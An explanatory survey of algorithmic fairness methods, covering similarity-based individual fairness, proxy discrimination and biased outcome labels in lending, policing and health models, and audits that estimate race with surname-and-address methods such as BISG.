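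Similarity is difficult to measure even in simple cases. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of a company choosing two employees from three applicants. One has a bachelor's degree and another has a master's, and both have a year of experience. The company has to decide how similar these two are, and whether either is more similar to the third applicant.

How similar two people appear also depends on which records are available. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, note that some American high schools, particularly in low-income districts, do not offer Advanced Placement (AP) classes, which teach college-level material. If a college includes AP grades in its similarity measure, two equally able and diligent students can look very different because only one could take the classes.

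Fleisher argues that choosing a measure of similarity requires a prior judgement about what is fair. He compares two universities. One learns from past decisions to prefer white applicants, who are more likely to succeed there because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores, partly because the test may be biased and partly because they have less access to test preparation. Its measure counts a white applicant with an SAT score of 1400 and a Black applicant with 1250 as similar. With a suitable measure, each university can satisfy the condition that similar applicants be treated similarly, so only a moral judgement can distinguish them.

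Dwork and colleagues suggest that machine learning could partly automate the construction of a similarity measure, for instance by finding which characteristics best predict the outcome. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, objects that the auditor would then be using one algorithm to judge the fairness of another, and would need a way to know that the first was fair. Equally accurate models can also rely on different characteristics, and each would give a different measure.

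Eva adds that if the outcome is more common in one group, the characteristics that predict it will probably include proxies for group membership. The groups will then count as very dissimilar under the measure, and the condition will allow a system to treat them very differently. A biased outcome label could have the same effect, because it creates a difference in the recorded outcomes that the model can learn.

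### Learning the measure from a human arbiter

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes learning the similarity measure from a person. This arbiter knows the field, has no explicit biases and can recognise who is similar to whom, but does not have to explain why. The arbiter answers two kinds of question. Comparisons, such as whether applicant a is more like b or c, are fairly easy. Numerical questions, such as how far a is from b on a scale from 0 to 1, are much harder, so the method uses as few as possible.

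With 1,000 applicants there are almost 500,000 pairs, far too many to ask about. Ilvento's method starts by choosing one applicant, r, as a reference point. The arbiter's comparisons put everyone else in order of their distance from r, which takes roughly as many steps as sorting a list. A few numerical questions then attach approximate distances to the ordering. The learned distance between two applicants x and y is

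|d(r, x) − d(r, y)|

If x is 0.3 from r and y is 0.5 from r, x and y must be at least 0.2 apart, because otherwise the route from r to y through x would be shorter than the direct one. The learned distance therefore never exceeds the true one, apart from a small rounding error. Underestimating is safe because any system that satisfies the condition with the shorter distances also satisfies it with the true ones.

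But underestimates can make the condition needlessly strict. Two applicants who are both 0.3 from the reference point r have a learned distance of zero, although their true distance could be as much as 0.6. Ilvento reduces this problem by using several reference points and taking the largest of the resulting distances.

The guarantee holds only if the arbiter's own distances are right. In the college example, an arbiter who sees test scores and does not know about the bias would place two equally able applicants 0.10 apart. The learned measure could then overestimate distances between the groups, and the biased system could pass again. Ilvento recognises that arbiters can judge only from the information they receive, and suggests letting them ask for more. For example, an arbiter might need to ask whether an applicant missed a year of school because of illness or suspension.

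An arbiter with no explicit biases may still have implicit ones. Fleisher points out that averaging many arbiters' judgements would not remove a bias they all share.

Fleisher knew of no work in this area that explicitly considered implicit bias, but Ilvento had suggested a check for it. If an arbiter says a sensitive characteristic should not affect a particular judgement, other arbiters make the same judgement with that information removed or changed. A different result is a reason to look more closely. Ilvento does not present this as a complete solution. In the college example, hiding group membership could make matters worse, because the arbiters could no longer correct for the test's bias.

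Arbiters may also disagree about what similarity means. Ilvento considers such disagreement useful because people can discuss a specific pair of applicants more productively than an abstract definition of fairness. Ilvento leaves open who should choose the arbiters and whether disadvantaged groups should select some of them.

Fleisher also objects that for some tasks no numerical measure of similarity can exist. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, but their grades and test scores are the same, and an admissions committee cannot choose between them. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, but the committee still cannot choose. If being unable to choose means that the two are equally far from an ideal applicant, Bridget must be as far from the ideal as Claire was before the retake and as Claire is after it. But Claire has improved, so she must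 also be closer to the ideal than before, and no set of numbers can satisfy all three requirements.

The argument works only if a committee that can't decide between two applicants is treated as judging them equal. Ilvento also describes a version of the method that lets arbiters declare a comparison too close to call. Suppose Claire's distance from the ideal falls from 0.30 to 0.29 and Bridget's is 0.295. The committee might be unable to detect such small differences between two unlike applicants, yet still see that a higher score improves Claire's application. In that case, a numerical measure could still exist. Fleisher's objection remains if charity work and scientific achievement have no common scale, however carefully the committee judges them.

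### Arbitrary treatment of similar people

Similarity tests are good at detecting arbitrary decisions. Suppose a firm interviews a minority candidate who scored 40 on its skills test, rejects another who scored 80, and interviews majority candidates who scored 80. The rejected candidate is at distance zero from the majority candidates it interviewed, so the firm violates the condition, even if it interviews the same share of each group. The test would also detect what Dwork and colleagues call reverse tokenism, in which a firm rejects one well-qualified majority candidate so it can point to them when minority candidates complain.

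A violation also involves two particular people whose records anyone can compare. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that every failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence of this kind. Such evidence is easier to contest than a difference between group averages. If the firm shows that the two candidates differed in a relevant way that the measure left out, the auditor can correct the measure.

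Eva replies that statistical metrics can detect many of the same cases. If a firm regularly swapped the scores of qualified and unqualified minority candidates, its error rates for that group would rise and its scores would no longer be calibrated. But those metrics require a recorded outcome, which may be biased or not exist yet, whereas a similarity test needs only the inputs and the decisions.

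A similarity-based metric can therefore sometimes reveal the effects of a biased outcome label. A model that can tell the groups apart may learn the label's errors for one group, as in the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues. If the hospital's model did this, patients in group 1 would get lower scores than other patients with the same diagnoses and blood tests. An auditor who compared matched patients could see the difference without knowing who really needed care.

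A similarity-based metric works only if the inputs are equally accurate for both groups. If the records miss illnesses in group 1 patients who had never seen a doctor, the auditor would match these sick patients with healthy patients from group 0, find that both had low scores, and see nothing wrong. Comparisons within group 1 could be more informative. If two patients in group 1 had seen a doctor and received the same diagnoses but got different scores, the hospital would have to explain why, whatever the records missed about the rest of the group.

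Fleisher concludes that a clear violation is evidence of unfairness, and that a pass is weaker evidence of fairness, which other findings can outweigh. The college example shows that a violation between people from different groups still needs checking, because it may result from a correction for a biased test.

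## Proxies among a system's inputs

Deleting the protected attribute from a system's inputs does not ensure fairness, because other inputs can carry the same information. Dwork and colleagues call the deletion "fairness through blindness" and the duplicated information "redundant encoding". A well-known example is redlining, in which banks refuse to serve a neighbourhood because its residents are poor or people of colour.

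A model can do something similar without anyone intending it. If group membership helps predict the recorded outcome, a model without the group column will give weight to inputs that help reconstruct group membership, such as employer or first name.

### How inputs reveal a group

Many lenders look for proxies by checking each input separately. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) cites research which found that they combine expert review with correlations, and keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. Sharma, who works at the American lender Upstart, objects that an input's overall correlation with a protected trait can be low even when one of its values reveals that trait. Suppose 20 of 1,000 female applicants and none of 1,000 male applicants attended a women's college. The correlation between attendance and sex is only 0.10, but every applicant who attended is a woman, and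 a flexible model can treat those 20 differently.

Sharma's test therefore finds the range of an input's values in which group members are most concentrated, and divides the odds of membership in that range by the odds among all applicants. Suppose a lender flags any input for which this ratio reaches 19. If half of all applicants are women, the lender will flag an input when women make up 95% of the applicants in that range. For a minority that makes up 3% of all applicants, the lender will flag an input when the minority's share in that range reaches 37%. A fixed limit of 95% for every group would require a ratio of about 614 for that minority, so the lender would miss many proxies for small groups.

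Checking inputs one at a time also misses combinations. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, give an example from a German credit dataset, which contains no single women borrowing to buy a car. Imagine one rule that approves single men who want a car loan, and another that approves single people who want a car loan. The two rules make the same decision about every applicant in the data, but changing an applicant's recorded sex can change the result only under the rule that mentions sex. Sonna and Grastien prove that such a pair of rules exists whenever known facts about real people let one input reveal the protected attribute in some context. (The rules would diverge as soon as a single woman applied for a car loan, and her absence from this dataset may be an accident.)

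An input that could reveal someone's group does not always act as a proxy for it in a system's decisions. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, distinguish proxy capacity (how well an input can recreate the protected attribute) from proxy use (how far the input influences predictions). A photograph of a face reveals skin colour, but a face recognition system may not use skin colour in a way that disadvantages anyone. Screening the inputs measures only capacity, so an auditor who wants to measure use has to examine the model, for instance by changing an input and recording how the predictions change.

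### Setting a proxy to another value

Kilbertus and colleagues define a predictor as having proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to another value changes the distribution of the prediction. They intervene on the proxy because it is hard to say what changing a person's race or sex would mean, whereas anyone can change the name on an application. Changing the proxy also changes whatever it influences, so the definition covers indirect effects as well as direct ones.

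Their linear model shows why the indirect effects matter. Suppose a lender has recorded the wealth of each applicant's neighbourhood, Q, and a credit rating, X. The two groups are equally large, and

- Q := 2A + noise
- X := 2A + 0.5Q + noise
- R := λQ + 2X

where the noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and λ is the weight that the lender gives to neighbourhood. Replacing X in the last line by its own equation gives

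R = (λ + 2 × 0.5)Q + 2 × (2A + noise)

so the score depends on the neighbourhood unless λ = −1.

| What the lender does | Weight on Q | Effect of one more unit of Q on the score | Gap between the groups' average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops Q | 0 | +1 | 6 |
| Cancels the influence of Q | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Subtracts everything Q predicts about X | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Equalizes the groups' averages | −3 | −2 | 0 |

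If the lender drops the neighbourhood, each extra unit of neighbourhood wealth still adds 1 point to the score, because it raises the credit rating by 0.5 and the rating has a weight of 2. To cancel this effect, the lender has to keep the neighbourhood as an input and give it a weight of −1. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that dropping a proxy is enough if it influences none of the other inputs.

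It is easy to make the mistake of subtracting everything Q predicts about X. A regression of credit rating on neighbourhood gives a slope of 1 instead of 0.5, because group membership raises both variables. A lender that used this slope would penalise people for living in wealthier neighbourhoods. But a lender that considered only the gap between groups would prefer this correction to the right one, and would prefer a weight of −3 to either.

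The right correction leaves a gap of 4 points, because group membership also affects the credit rating by routes that bypass the neighbourhood. Kilbertus and colleagues' definition permits this influence because it does not pass through the proxy. Anyone who objects to the remaining gap needs a stricter criterion, such as one that allows only routes through resolving variables.

Counting indirect effects can also produce surprising results. Weerts and colleagues imagine a model that selects software engineers mainly by years of programming experience and gives almost no weight to degree subject. Computer science students start programming earlier, so changing an applicant's degree subject would change their experience and therefore their score. Under the definition, the model could then count as discriminating through degree subject, although it barely uses that input. Whether that result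 is sensible depends on why someone labelled degree subject a proxy.

The calculation also requires a correct causal graph and a good estimate of the 0.5. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a valid graph may be hard to construct, and they did not test the method on data.

### When an extra input makes predictions worse

A proxy can do further harm if the recorded outcome is biased. Developers often include every available input, reasoning that useful ones improve predictions and a model will ignore the rest. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this reasoning can fail when a model learns from a biased label.

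Their main example is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for offending. To see the problem, suppose two districts have 1,000 people each, and 400 in each have committed an offence. Police arrested 80% of the offenders in the heavily policed district and 20% in the other. Half of the past offenders will offend again, nobody else will offend, and police will arrest the same share of offenders in each district as before.

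| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| No past arrest: people | 680 | 920 |
| No past arrest: will offend | 40 (5.9%) | 160 (17.4%) |
| No past arrest: police will arrest | 32 (4.7%) | 32 (3.5%) |
| Past arrest: people | 320 | 80 |
| Past arrest: will offend | 160 (50%) | 40 (50%) |
| Past arrest: police will arrest | 128 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

The districts have the same overall rate of offending. But a clean record is better evidence of innocence where police catch most offenders, so among people with no past arrest, those in the heavily policed district are less likely to offend, yet still more likely to be arrested. The reversal appears because the arrest record is a collider, a variable with two causes, here offending and policing. Comparing people with the same value of a collider can create a correlation between its causes even if none exists in the population.

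A model trained on arrests would learn to give higher scores to people from the heavily policed district. Adding the district to a model that already uses past arrests raises the AUC for predicting arrests from 0.77 to 0.79, which a developer with only arrest data would see as an improvement, but it lowers the AUC for predicting offending from 0.69 to 0.63.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general result. Let X be the inputs already in the model and Z the extra one, and let R be the best possible prediction of the recorded outcome from both. After rearranging their formula, adding Z changes the mean squared error against the true outcome by

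E[Var(R | X)] − 2E[Cov(R, Y* | X)]

where E is an average over everyone. The variance is the amount by which Z moves the scores of people who have the same X, and it always adds error. The covariance measures how well those movements follow the true outcome. In the table, the covariance is zero among people with a past arrest and negative among the others, so adding the district must make the predictions of offending worse.

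When the score is linear in Z, the theorem implies that the developer should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, Z is positively correlated with the recorded outcome and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. The same holds if Z is uncorrelated with the true outcome but still changes the score. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the formula implies that including Z also does harm if the signs agree but a unit of Z raises the recorded outcome more than twice as much as the true one.

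This result requires systematic error. If the recorded outcome equals the true outcome plus independent random noise, more inputs generally help, as developers assume.

The study's own policing model uses continuous variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Policing affects arrests with strength α and offending with strength β, offending affects arrests with strength γ, and past and future offending have a covariance of δ. An earlier version, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), works out the signs algebraically. Among people with the same past arrests, heavier policing always goes with more future arrests, but if β = 0, the covariance between policing and future offending is −αγδ, which is negative. With β = 0 and α, γ and δ set to 0.4, as in the study, policing's covariance is 0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future offending. The formulas imply that leaving policing out gives better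 predictions of offending until β reaches about 0.37.

Some evidence supports the assumption that arrest rates depend on location. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle which found that the concentration of police led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people. Another study they cite used the movement of mobile phones to measure speeding, and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped.

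To make the example more realistic, they used 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic white people in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. The other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Because nobody had recorded actual offending, the researchers simulated it, giving each person a probability of

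σ(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ)

where σ is the logistic function and Z is 1 for a heavily policed area. With ρ = −0.5, for example, a 30-year-old with one past arrest has a 21% chance of offending in a heavily policed area and a 31% chance elsewhere. The smaller model predicted offending better when ρ was negative, and the larger model did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The experiment shows what each assumption implies, but the arrest data cannot show which value of ρ is correct.

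A second case used health data that included a measure of need. The researchers took a synthetic version of the data from the original health-cost audit and trained two models to predict future costs. The larger model had 150 predictors, including past costs, age, sex and race. The smaller one had 128, all describing current health. Whatever the number of places in the programme, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

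This evidence is stronger than the simulated offending because the label and the measure of need both came from patients' records, although the released data only approximate the originals. The researchers removed past costs and demographic variables together, so the comparison does not show how much harm each did. Removing them also does not make cost a good label, since the original audit found that a model trained directly on health selected more of the patients in need. Where measuring the true outcome for everyone would cost too much, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it for a smaller sample and using that sample to choose the inputs.

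### Strong proxies and biased labels

The policing example involves a single proxy, but modern systems often have hundreds of inputs that jointly reveal group membership. In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, false negative labels for a disadvantaged group did the most damage in datasets whose inputs revealed the group most clearly. Those datasets also differed in other ways, such as subject and the groups' true rates, so the comparison alone could not show that proxies were responsible.

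The researchers therefore varied the proxies within the same dataset. They removed the input most closely correlated with the protected attribute, retrained the model, and repeated this until the remaining inputs could predict the attribute no better than chance. At each stage they tested several amounts of label bias. As the proxies became weaker, the same number of false labels produced a smaller gap in true positive rates. The gap shrank more in the income data, which started with strong proxies for sex, than in the employment data, whose proxies for ethnicity were weak from the start.

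Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, derive a formula for this effect. Suppose evaluators add b points on average to every man's score and subtract b points from every woman's, whatever else is in the application. A model that predicts these scores as well as possible from inputs X will give

E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + b × (2π(X) − 1)

where π(X) is the probability, given the inputs, that the applicant is a man. If the inputs reveal gender perfectly, π is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the model reproduces the full bias of b points in each direction. If they contain no information about gender, π is the same for everyone and the model adds the same amount to every score. The model inherits the bias to the extent that its inputs encode the group.

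Isley and colleagues tested this with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated those scores as correct, added a male advantage with b between 0 and 2.5, and trained models on the altered scores. The inputs were mainly text embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a document. The researchers left out gender, but a model could still predict it from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%.

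They then used language models to produce male and female versions of each application, changing names, pronouns and similar clues. This changed the estimated probability that an applicant was male by 0.91 on average. The formula therefore predicts that b = 1 adds 2 × 0.91 = 1.8 points to the difference between the two versions. The measured bias closely followed the prediction. With b = 2.5, hardly any women were among the top 20% of applicants.

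Even without added label bias, the model scored the male versions 0.64 points lower on average, though this estimate was imprecise. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings did not capture some qualities that mattered for admission and correlated with gender, so the model used gender in their place. An input proxy can therefore cause bias even when the label is correct.

Removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues before computing the embeddings reduced the AUC for gender only to 81.3%. Choosing what to include worked better. With the admissions staff, the researchers drew up a rubric of 396 measures, such as grades in particular courses and years of work experience, and had a language model extract them from each application. A model could predict gender from these measures with an AUC of 61.7%. Admissions models trained on the rubric showed almost no bias when gender clues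 changed, and they selected the best applicants according to the original scores. Models that used the embeddings predicted the biased scores better, so a developer who had only those scores would have rejected the rubric.

The test favoured the rubric in one respect, because the staff whose scores were treated as correct had helped to write the rubric, which was based on their scoring guide. The rubric also offered little protection against bias in favour of something it measured. When the researchers added points for degrees in economics, business and engineering, which were held mostly by men, the quality of the selected class fell as they added more points. A biased label can give an input the wrong weight even when that input is relevant to the decision.

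### Proxies that are also legitimate predictors

Many inputs that reveal group membership also help to predict the true outcome. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst as saying that criteria "genuinely relevant in making rational and well-informed decisions" can also be reliable proxies, and that withholding them often reduces accuracy. Credit scores, for example, differ between demographic groups, but Sharma notes that practitioners have agreed to accept them.

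Accuracy justifies using an input only if the recorded outcome is a sound measure of the true outcome. In Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' model, including neighbourhood improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of offending when neighbourhood has little effect on offending. Anyone who defends an input as a legitimate predictor therefore has to explain why it predicts the true outcome.

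A causal graph can help explain why an input predicts an outcome. Weerts and colleagues compare two inputs that correlate with a protected attribute and with the outcome. In one example, women drive more carefully than men and are more likely to work part-time, so a car insurer can use part-time work to predict claims, but only because it indicates sex. In the other, education affects both an applicant's vocabulary and their religious belief. An employer that uses vocabulary to predict qualifications may disadvantage religious applicants, but vocabulary is useful because it reflects education, not religion.

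The graphs suggest different remedies. The insurer could measure driving directly, and part-time work would then add nothing to its predictions. The employer could ask about education directly, but religious applicants would still be at a disadvantage because education itself differs between the groups.

Auditors face the same problem when they choose which variables to adjust for. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) explains that adjusting for a proxy can hide discrimination, while leaving out a legitimate factor can distort the estimate. A postcode could be a proxy or a legitimate factor. If a lender charges more in one neighbourhood because of its residents' race, comparing applicants within neighbourhoods will miss the discrimination. If the neighbourhood affects the value of the property that secures the loan, ignoring location could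 make a fair lender look biased.

The regression test for proxies, run with and without group membership, can also go wrong for statistical reasons. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* applied it to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual formula flagged none of them, but it treats the two regressions as independent even though both use the same prices. A corrected formula found a statistically significant shift for all 34, and for 16 of them the shift also exceeded the study's size threshold. Because the data described postcodes instead of individual drivers and relied on guesses about race, the study presents the results as an illustration and does not judge any insurer. Even an accurately measured shift would not show which causal graph produced it.

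The lender can also alter an input instead of keeping it unchanged or deleting it. Sharma gives the example of length of credit history, which helps to predict repayment but can reveal age. A lender could cap the highest values, so that an applicant with 50 years of credit history looked the same as one with 20. This would keep some of the information about repayment while revealing less about age. Kilbertus and colleagues' correction similarly removes the influence of neighbourhood from the credit rating and keeps the rest.

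The legal consequences depend on how a court classifies the input. Weerts and colleagues explain that European Union law generally allows no justification for direct discrimination. This includes decisions based on something inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex. Indirect discrimination can be lawful if the decision-maker justifies it. American employment law allows a defence of business necessity, and the person challenging the employer has the burden of finding an equally effective algorithm with fewer proxies, according to *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*.

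People still have to decide which influences are acceptable. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a program that finds uses of proxies inside a model and removes the inappropriate ones, but it relies on a "normative judgment oracle" to identify which uses are inappropriate. Kilbertus and colleagues likewise leave the choice of proxies to whoever draws the graph. In the lending example, a bank might argue that neighbourhood wealth is a fair consideration because it affects an applicant's finances, while a regulator might object that past segregation determined who lives where. Even if they agreed on every arrow and on the effect of 1 point per unit, they could still disagree about whether the bank should remove that effect.

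## Audits that have to guess group membership

Most fairness tests compare groups, so the auditor has to know which group each person belongs to. Many organisations don't record this. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that American lenders must not discriminate by race, but generally may not ask people applying for credit cards or car loans what their race is. Mortgages are an exception, because a separate law requires lenders to report applicants' race. Health plans often lack the data because it is expensive to collect and many patients are reluctant to answer for fear of discrimination, according to Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*.

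Auditors who lack data on group membership use a group proxy, usually a guess based on names and addresses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, relied on such guesses in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank in 2013 over car loans to minority borrowers. In 2023 Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a rule that would require life insurers to guess customers' race and test for racial gaps every year.

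Federal enforcement has since weakened. The Federal Trade Commission and other agencies no longer pursue disparate-impact claims, which concern neutral policies that harm one group more than another (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). In October 2026 two organisations sued over the CFPB's decision to remove or narrow three protections in its lending rules (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

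### From a surname and an address to a probability

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with a census table that gives the racial make-up of the people with each surname. It then looks up what share of each racial group lives in the person's neighbourhood. For each group, it multiplies the two figures, and it divides the result by the total for all groups:

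P(race r | surname, place) = P(r | surname) × P(place | r) / Σ P(r′ | surname) × P(place | r′)

Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood rate gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for Black and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2/(1.2 + 0.7), or 63%.

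Multiplying the figures assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, give the counterexample of an Asian American named Gupta, who is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States, but they still find the probabilities generally accurate. A common variant, BIFSG, adds first names. *ℓBISG* (2026) adapts the method to places that have no table of names by race, using lists of names for each group, and one of its tests predicts religious sect in Lebanon.

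The auditor still has to turn probabilities into groups. The auditor can label everyone with their most probable race, label only those whose probability exceeds a threshold and drop the rest, or use the probabilities as weights. With weights, the applicant above counts as 63% of a Black applicant and 37% of a white one.

### How wrong labels mix the groups

Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in group 0 and 40% in group 1. Of the people whom the auditor labels as group 0, 90% belong to it, and of those labelled as group 1, 80% do. The measured approval rates are

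- labelled group 0: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%
- labelled group 1: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%

A gap of 20 points therefore looks like 14. If c₀ and c₁ are the shares of each label that are correct, the general formula is

measured gap = (c₀ + c₁ − 1) × true gap

An auditor who knows c₀ and c₁ can reverse the calculation and recover the true gap, here 14/0.7 = 20 points.

The share of each group's labels that are correct depends on the sizes of the groups as well as on the method. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants belong to group 0 and the method mislabels 5% of them, or 45 people, as group 1. If it correctly labels 80 of the 100 members of group 1, then 80 of the 125 group 1 labels, or 64%, are correct.

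The formula assumes that, within each group, the lender approves people at the same rate whether or not the auditor labelled them correctly.

### When labelling errors are related to the decision

Labels based on addresses tend to be right for people who live among their own group and wrong for people who don't. The formula fails if the lender treats the mislabeled people differently from the rest of their group. Suppose an auditor labels everyone in Northside as group 0 and everyone in Southside as group 1. Northside has 80 applicants from group 0 and 20 from group 1, and Southside has the reverse. In every row of the table, the lender approves 60 of the 100 applicants in group 0 and 40 of the 100 in group 1, so the true gap is always 20 percentage points.

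| Number approved | Group 0, Northside (of 80) | Group 0, Southside (of 20) | Group 1, Northside (of 20) | Group 1, Southside (of 80) | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to decisions | 48 | 12 | 8 | 32 | 12 points |
| Northside applicants do better | 56 | 4 | 16 | 24 | 44 points |
| Southside's group 0 applicants do well | 44 | 16 | 6 | 34 | 0 |
| The same pattern, more extreme | 40 | 20 | 4 | 36 | −12 points |

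In the second row, Northside is richer and both groups succeed more often there. The auditor counts the successful members of group 1 as group 0 and the unsuccessful members of group 0 as group 1, which exaggerates the gap. In the last two rows, the group 0 applicants in Southside might be well-paid newcomers, and the group 1 applicants in Northside might be students with little income. The mislabelling then hides or reverses the gap.

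Mortgage data resemble the second row. Chen and colleagues took about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012 that included self-reported race, then guessed each applicant's race from the census tract alone. The guessed labels overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, mainly because lenders approved Black and Hispanic applicants less often in tracts where their own group predominated than elsewhere. Raising the probability required to assign a label from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and left 63% of applicants without a label, up from 6.5%.

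The same data understated the gaps when weights were used instead of labels. Weighting is accurate only if race is unrelated to the decision among people with the same proxy values, such as the same tract. If a lender approves Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants from the same tract, weighting spreads each decision across both groups, which hides part of the difference.

### Car insurance premiums in North Carolina

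Audits often use regression to adjust for legitimate factors such as age. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* tested the effect of replacing real race with guessed race in such a regression. North Carolina's voter file contains names, addresses and self-reported race. The researchers took 1,851,858 voters with driving licences in 100 ZIP codes and assigned each the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. They then labelled each voter with the most probable race according to BIFSG.

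The labels were correct for 81% of voters, including 86% of those labelled white and 74% of those labelled Black. However, the method labelled almost a third of Black voters as white. The table shows how much more each group paid than white voters:

| Extra monthly premium | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
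| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |

For the middle column, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for their self-reported group, so that only mixing could change the gaps. Voters labelled Black then paid only $2.08 more than the true white average, because 22% of them were white. Voters labelled white paid $0.37 above it, because 11% of them were Black and some belonged to other groups. The gap between the two labelled groups was therefore $1.71, about a third less than the true gap.

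With the actual premiums, the estimated gap for Black voters was $3.42, about 29% too large. The method overcounted Black voters in ZIP codes where Black people were over-represented, and its errors were still correlated with premiums after the researchers controlled for each area's racial make-up, income, poverty and unemployment.

After the premium regression was adjusted for age, sex and the area's economic conditions, guessing race still overstated the gap for Black voters. The gap was $2.27 with guessed race and $1.74 with self-reported race. For Asian voters the two figures were almost identical, so an auditor could not correct every group's gap by the same factor.

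Premiums in this dataset vary only by ZIP code, age and sex, so location probably matters more than it would with individual customers' prices. But the results show that an audit could go wrong in either direction. Colorado's draft requires further tests only when a gap is statistically significant and above a set size. Mixing could therefore let an insurer avoid those tests, and errors related to price could trigger them needlessly.

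### Rankings that look fair

Guessed labels can also hide bias in a ranking. *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) describes a recruitment tool that ranks Bob first, then Charles, Alicia and Clair. The man ranks higher in all four pairs of a man and a woman. Suppose a program that guesses gender mislabels Charles as a woman and Clair as a man. The order becomes man, woman, woman, man. The supposed men now rank higher in two of the four pairs, so the ranking appears perfectly fair.

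The study uses two ranking processes to prove that more data would not necessarily expose the error. In the first, scores range from 0 to 2 regardless of group, and the program labels everyone who scores at least 1 as group 1. In the second, all members of group 1 score between 1 and 2, everyone else scores below 1, and every label is correct. The scores and labels have the same joint distribution in both processes, although the first ranking is fair and the second is as unfair as possible.

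The auditor therefore needs an assumption about the errors, and Ghazimatin and colleagues derive corrections for two such assumptions. The first is that the guessed label is unrelated to the score among people who truly belong to the same group. This might hold if the program guesses gender from names and the score comes from a cognitive test. The second is that true group membership is unrelated to the score among people with the same guessed label. This might hold if the ranking system itself uses the guessed label and has no other information about group membership.

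The first correction increases the measured difference and the second reduces it. Suppose the groups are equally large and the program mislabels 10% of one and 20% of the other. If the measured difference between the groups' chances of ranking higher is 20 points, the true difference is about 28 points under the first assumption and 14 under the second. An auditor can't tell which assumption is right from the program's error rates alone.

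In tests on real names, the first correction brought the estimates much closer to the truth. The researchers guessed the gender of Goodreads authors from their first names, and whether footballers were English or German from their surnames. The tests of the second correction are weaker evidence that it works in practice, because the researchers built the rankings to make the assumption hold.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

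An auditor can avoid such assumptions by calculating the range of gaps that the data allow. Kallus and colleagues combine two datasets: the lender's records, which contain decisions and addresses but not race, and census data, which contain race and addresses but not decisions. Suppose 20% of applicants from a neighbourhood belong to group 1 and the lender approved 60% of all applicants there. If it approved everyone in group 1, it approved 50% of group 0. If it approved nobody in group 1, it approved 75% of group 0. The gap could therefore be anything from 50 points in favour of group 1 to 75 points against it.

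In general, if a share p of applicants belongs to a group and the lender approves a share m of all applicants, the share who both belong to the group and get approval is between

max(0, p + m − 1) and min(p, m)

Adding up these limits across neighbourhoods gives bounds on the overall gap. Both datasets must describe the same population, but the method needs no assumption about how race and decisions are related within a neighbourhood.

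The range of possible gaps is often very wide. In a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, with county and income as proxies, every range contained the true gap but none ruled out a gap of zero. Better proxies can narrow the range enough to be useful. In data on the blood-thinning drug warfarin, genetic variants predicted both race and the right dose well. The bounds showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, a dosing algorithm recommended one less often for Asian patients than for others.

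### Comparing surnames

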